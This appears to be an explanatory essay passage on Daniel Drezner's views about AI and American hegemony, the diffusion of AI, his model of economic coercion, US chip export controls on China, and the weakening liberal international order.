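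Drezner wrote that nearly every bubble begins with a real change in the value of something, and that the trouble starts when investors overreact. In his view, AI technology would survive a crash, and the country best able to develop and exploit it might still be on its way to hegemony. This claim goes further than anything in his review. It also combines developing AI with exploiting it, which Ding separates, since a country might be very good at the first and bad at the second.

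In a crash, the companies that build AI would suffer first, and most of the biggest are American. But Ding's theory suggests that if other businesses kept using what those companies had already built, the United States could lose a great deal of money and still keep most of the productivity gains. A year later the boom was still going. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* (October 2026) that the spending had pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, so Drezner's worry about how companies would pay for it remains.

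### The evidence by late 2026

Chinese models are close behind American ones. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, which anyone can download, trailed the best publicly available closed models by about three months. Epoch AI, a research group, found a wider gap in hacking ability in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026). American companies also have stronger models that they have not released, so the gap may be larger. Still, a lead of months is small compared with a delay of decades. Unless the lead grows, who uses AI best, the question Ding raises, matters more than who builds it first.

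American businesses are still far from using AI widely. According to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), a quarter of them use it, but the share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Heavy use close to the industry that makes the technology, and much less elsewhere, is what we should expect early in its diffusion.

Comparisons with China are less settled. In the Hoover Institution's *The US-China AI Race* (2026), Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics distinguished races for frontier capabilities, diffusion at home and diffusion abroad, and discussed why China may not be as far ahead in adoption as many people assume. That assumption conflicts with Ding's expectation of an American lead. Zhou (2026), in *US Think Tank Surveyed 1,181 Chinese and US Firms*, reported that the survey found Chinese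 AI impressive in the physical world, including robots and factories. Choyleva (2026), in *China is betting on spreading AI*, argued that China can pursue frontier AI and deploy it widely at the same time, and that this may matter more to the rest of Asia than who has the smartest model.

The United States could be ahead in office software and China in manufacturing, which makes up a much larger share of its economy. Ding's prediction was reasonable when he made it, but these accounts do not confirm it.

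In October 2025 Drezner wrote that the benefit of spreading AI through the economy "remains unclear". His remark is now out of date about AI's usefulness for paid work, but it still describes profits fairly well. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues also introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent managed 2.5% then, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its model Claude Fable 5.2. But in McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit was flat at 37%.

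The gap between those two results looks like the delay that Ding and Drezner discussed, and AI might now shorten that delay. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027 unless governments or companies deliberately slow down (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, November 2026). Its main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one company. Faster research would bring better models sooner, but it would not by itself reorganise a hospital or retrain its staff. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that the speed of AI's effects will depend more on changes of this kind than on the models' abilities. Drezner leaned the same way in *Three Readings*, where he endorsed an essay by the political scientist Henry Farrell. Farrell wrote that new social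 technologies very rarely have dramatic immediate effects, especially when organisations have to change on a large scale to use them.

In the roundtable, Wei and Solingen asked whether AI differs from earlier technologies because it replaces workers so quickly that its own replication drives diffusion. If it does, both Ding's theory and Drezner's objection to it would be undermined. AI agents can already do some of the work of fitting AI into a business, whereas people had to rewire factories for electricity. If agents come to do most of that work, a country will need fewer trained engineers to spread AI, and the American advantage that Ding identified will matter less. The quality and number of a country's AI systems would matter more, as those who believe in a race expect. The gains might also arrive within a single presidential term, which would give politicians the reason to plan for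 them that Drezner thought they lacked.

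## Technology, economic coercion and the liberal international order in Drezner's work

Drezner and Ding argued about how technology changes the balance of power. In his 2019 article on technology, Drezner added that world politics also affects the pace of innovation. With AI, fear of a rival has led governments to spend more and to restrict what companies may sell. The clearest example of these restrictions is the American limits on selling AI chips to China. Drezner has studied this kind of economic pressure since the 1990s.

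### Nuclear weapons, the Internet and AI

The 2019 article focuses on two innovations of the last century, nuclear weapons and the Internet. Drezner argued that a new technology creates winners and losers, changes what governments and other actors want, and gives them an opening to create new norms and organisations. These effects depend on the nature of the technology and on how far the public sector drives the innovation.

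The American government built the atomic bomb during World War II, partly because it feared that Germany would build one first. Governments have owned every nuclear weapon since, so they could negotiate limits with one another and set up an agency to inspect nuclear plants. The Internet also began with public money. In his *Foreign Affairs* essay *This Time Is Different* (2019), Drezner called it an outgrowth of a Defense Department initiative and wrote that this origin gave the United States an outsize role in governing it. But private companies built most of what people now use online, and governments have had much less say over it than over nuclear weapons.

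AI is closer to the Internet in that private companies fund and own the leading American models, so a president who wanted to limit AI by treaty would have to bind those companies first. In cost, it is closer to nuclear weapons, since few organisations can afford the data centres needed to train a leading model, and the chips inside them come from very few suppliers. This comparison is an inference from Drezner's criteria, since AI is not one of the article's two main cases.

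### Why rivals concede so little

In *The Sanctions Paradox* (1999), Drezner defined economic coercion as a threat or act by one or more countries to disrupt economic exchange with another unless it gives in to a stated political demand. He began with the puzzle of why Iraq resisted broad international sanctions while Israel eventually conceded to pressure from the United States alone. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the United Nations imposed sanctions with more international cooperation than any earlier sanctions in modern history. The sanctions cost Iraq about half of its pre-war national product, but it gave up no territory until a military coalition drove it out. A year later, the United States withheld $10 billion in loan guarantees from Israel to stop it building settlements in the occupied territories. Prime Minister Yitzhak Shamir refused and lost the next election, and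 his successor agreed to a freeze.

Drezner's explanation is that Israel and the United States were allies and expected few serious conflicts, while Iraq expected many. Suppose sanctions would cost the target $10 billion. A friendly target will accept any demand that would cost it less than that. A hostile target thinks that giving in will also weaken it in later disputes. If it expects each dollar conceded now to cost it another dollar later, it will concede only up to $5 billion.

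The same expectation makes the other side keener to impose sanctions. If a friend refuses to give in, the country imposing sanctions has lost $2 billion and has nothing to show for it. If a rival refuses, it has at least lost more, and the country imposing sanctions has shown that it is tough. Hence the paradox, that countries most readily use sanctions where they will gain least. Drezner predicted four outcomes:

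| | Little future conflict expected | Much future conflict expected |
|---|---|---|
| **Sanctions would hurt the target far more than the sender** | Significant concessions | Moderate concessions |
| **Sanctions would hurt the target only slightly more** | No attempt at coercion | Minor concessions |

Two contrasting cases are weak evidence, and in Israel the concession came from a new government. But Drezner also tested the idea statistically in *Conflict expectations and the paradox of economic coercion* (1998) and reported strong support. The book adds a study of Russia's pressure on the fourteen other former Soviet republics.

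Drezner thinks economic coercion sometimes works. In *The Hidden Hand of Economic Coercion* (2003), he pointed out that a country that would rather concede than suffer sanctions has a reason to give in as soon as it is threatened. Most successes should therefore come before any sanctions are imposed, so scholars who count only imposed sanctions are looking mainly at targets that resist. In *How not to sanction* (2022), he warned that the ability to hurt a country is necessary for success but hardly sufficient. His literature review, *Global Economic Sanctions* (2024), concluded that coercion works better than scholars used to believe, but that its side effects are also much larger than they thought.

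### China's hold over American debt

When Drezner published *Bad Debts* in 2009, ten years after *The Sanctions Paradox*, China had lent the United States so much money that many people in Washington worried about what Beijing might demand in return. He examined two disputes, one over how to regulate sovereign wealth funds, which invest money for governments, and one over protecting Chinese investments in the United States. He found that China's wealth helped it resist American pressure but could not make Washington change its policies.

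Drezner updated the argument in testimony to a congressional commission, *U.S. Debt to China* (2010). A Chinese general had just suggested selling American bonds to punish Washington for an arms sale to Taiwan. Drezner could find only two concessions that China's financial power had won from the United States: softer language about human rights and a delay in a presidential meeting with the Dalai Lama. China had gained nothing on Taiwan, Iran, naval surveillance or trade.

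The threat to sell dollar assets was weak because carrying it out would have hurt China. In a talk recorded in the Strauss Center's *Bad Debts* (2009), Drezner said that a debt of a couple of billion dollars to China is the borrower's problem, but one of $2.3 trillion "is China's problem". About two-thirds of China's foreign holdings were in dollars, so a sale that pushed the dollar down would have reduced the value of the rest. He calculated that a 10% rise in China's currency would mean a paper loss of 3% of its GDP. A weaker dollar would also have hurt Chinese exporters, whose second-largest market was the United States.

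China did win concessions from smaller countries with money. In 2007 it bought $300 million of Costa Rican bonds and gave the country $150 million in aid, and Costa Rica switched its diplomatic recognition from Taiwan to Beijing.

The United States is in a stronger position with chips than China was with bonds. A ban on chip sales costs Nvidia and its competitors revenue but does not devalue an asset the American government owns. China's reluctance to give in to a rival is the same problem in both cases.

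### Chip controls as coercion and as denial

In a 2024 book review for H-Diplo's *RJISSF Roundtable 16-19*, Drezner wrote that the United States had dramatically increased sanctions on Russia and export controls on China without any new insight into whether "these attempts at economic coercion will achieve their goals". He did not apply his own model to the controls there, so any conclusion about chips drawn from it is an inference.

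Drezner's definition of coercion requires a demand, and the Biden administration's export controls hardly included one. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said in The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025) that strong controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment "should not be up for negotiation". He wanted to keep the technology from China regardless of how China behaved. Drezner has a separate category for such policies, strategic denial, which he set out in the slides for a January lecture, *What We Know and Don't Know About Economic Sanctions* (2026).

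The second Trump administration then made the controls negotiable. In August 2025 it reversed a ban on selling China two AI chips, Nvidia's H20 and AMD's MI308, The Wire China reported. That December Trump also approved sales of the H200, a much better Nvidia chip, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that he seemed to have gotten nothing from China in return.

Drezner's model predicts that Washington would win only moderate concessions by bargaining with the chip controls, even if losing the chips hurts China far more than it hurts the United States. China's leaders expect a long rivalry and would worry that one concession would invite the next demand. The H200 decision fits that prediction but is a poor test of it, since Trump may not have asked for anything.

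The chip controls fit another of Drezner's generalisations less well. In a chapter for the Gates Forum's *Sanctions and the Symphony of Power* (2024), he argued that American sanctions have a ratchet effect like the one he saw in the list of national security threats. Politicians find them easy to impose and hard to lift, because anyone who proposes lifting them looks weak. His example was Cuba, whose communist government has outlasted decades of American sanctions. Yet Trump loosened the controls twice in 2025. One likely reason is that Nvidia wants to sell to China, whereas no American company of its size had as much to gain from trade with Cuba.

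The controls work as denial if Chinese laboratories end up with less computing power, even if China agrees to nothing. Drezner thinks denial is rarely possible, because nearly every supplier country must cooperate, traders gain a motive to smuggle, and the target can find substitutes. But he allows a partial exception for goods with a monopoly supplier, such as high-tech military equipment.

Advanced AI chips come close to that exception. Nvidia has more than 85% of the market. The Carnegie Endowment put its H200, a March 2024 chip that is no longer Nvidia's best, about 30% ahead of the best Chinese chip, Huawei's Ascend 910C. Carnegie did not expect China to close the gap in computing power soon. Restrictions on chipmaking equipment have also hurt China. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), which compares today's controls with those of the Cold War, cites reports that Chinese chipmakers were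 short of machines and could produce only limited numbers of usable chips.

Chinese companies could get around the controls by renting Nvidia chips in data centres outside China. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. It requires a licence for advanced chips meant for data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

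The best evidence that the new rule will slow Chinese laboratories concerns Moonshot, which makes the Kimi models. *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (The Business Times, November 2026) cites unnamed sources who say the company expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all remote access to chips abroad. Going from six months to twelve would make its newest model about three months older on average, even if each release matched the best in the world on the day it came out. Kimi's present gap of about three months is a poor guide to how Moonshot would do under the rule, because the company reached it while it could still rent chips abroad.

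Much will depend on whether data-centre operators obey the remote-access rule. In his Gates Forum chapter, Drezner contrasted traders, who will break an embargo if the profit is high enough, with international banks, which often go further than sanctions require because they need access to American markets. In his slides, he places denial nearer to the traders, with mixed motives and patchy compliance. But a large operator abroad may behave more like a bank, because it will want to keep buying American chips. If so, the rule should be easier to enforce than a ban on smuggling chips into China.

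The controls also give China a reason to build its own chip industry, which another reviewer in the H-Diplo roundtable thought had been their main effect so far. ICLE, the International Center for Law & Economics, pointed out that whether this matters depends on timing. If AI transforms economies and armies within two or three years, Chinese substitutes may arrive too late, and a shortage of chips would keep China from using advanced AI on a large scale even if it could copy the models. If AI takes decades to have its main effects, as Ding's history suggests, China has time to catch up, and the United States will have lost a customer and created a competitor. Drezner does not say in his work on sanctions which of these is more likely.

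He also warns in his slides that sanctioning great powers has "a risky track record", citing Japan in 1941, when an American oil embargo helped bring about the attack on Pearl Harbor. The comparison is imperfect because Japan's navy could not sail without oil, whereas China's armed forces can operate without the newest AI chips. Chinese leaders would have a similar motive to strike only if, as Ferguson fears, they came to see an American lead as permanent.

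### The liberal international order

Denial also depends on allies. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes how the Biden administration negotiated its controls with friendly countries that are important to the semiconductor industry. Those alliances are part of what scholars call the liberal international order, the system of open trade, alliances and international institutions that the United States did the most to build after 1945.

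Drezner used to be optimistic about the liberal international order. In *The System Worked* (2014), a book about the 2008 financial crisis, he argued that international economic institutions had done enough to prevent another Great Depression. In 2019 he still thought the crisis had left the United States more central to world finance, even though it began in the American housing market. But *This Time Is Different* mainly argued that the order was now in grave danger, mostly from within the United States.

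Drezner wrote that American foreign policy had survived its mistakes because of the country's strength and a political balance at home. Its strengths included a powerful military, the dollar, two oceans and more treaty allies than any country has ever had. At home, when supporters of intervention went too far, as in Iraq, supporters of restraint gained ground, and Congress pushed back against presidents. By 2019 he thought that both the strength and the balance were wearing away, and he compared the liberal international order to a Jenga tower, which stands while players pull out its blocks, "right until the moment it collapses". Most voters ignored foreign policy, few people trusted experts, and Congress had handed so much power to the president that Trump could legally undo what his predecessors had spent decades preserving, though Drezner considered Trump as much a symptom as a cause.

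Drezner predicted that presidents from opposite extremes would swing policy back and forth until nobody believed American promises. Voters instead replaced Trump with Joe Biden, a mainstream Democrat, but policy has swung anyway. On chips, for example, Biden's officials kept adding restrictions. Trump's officials withdrew one major rule and allowed sales that Biden's had blocked, then tightened the controls again in November 2026. An ally that gives up Chinese customers to support American policy can't be sure the policy will last.

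By 2026 Drezner's language was bleaker. His lecture slides list the "disintegration of the liberal international order" among the reasons governments want more sanctions. He called the use of tariffs as sanctions a new American problem. Such tariffs had brought some short-term wins, but in the long run he expected other countries to adopt anti-coercion measures and saw a threat to the dollar.

In his 1999 model, allies give in to American pressure more than rivals do because they do not expect to need their bargaining strength against the United States later. If Washington threatens them often enough, they will start to expect conflict and concede less, including when asked to keep chips and chipmaking machines from China. By this logic, quarrels over tariffs could weaken chip controls, though Drezner has not applied the model to AI in this way.

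Several of the American strengths Drezner describes also matter for AI. In *This Time Is Different*, he wrote that American universities and Silicon Valley attract the best people from around the world, and that immigration has spared the country some of the ageing problems of Europe and parts of Asia. He worried that fewer foreign students had enrolled in each of the previous two years. He thought that advantages such as excellent universities and deep capital markets tend to sustain themselves, because people go where others already are. In his view, they can survive a few setbacks, but a long period of hostility to immigrants could drive even close allies to look elsewhere.

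Drezner was explaining American power in general in that essay and did not mention AI. When he wrote about AI and hegemony in 2025, he pointed to Ding's theory and did not mention alliances, universities or immigration. His concern about foreign students is compatible with Ding's case for admitting them, but he raised it six years earlier and for other reasons.
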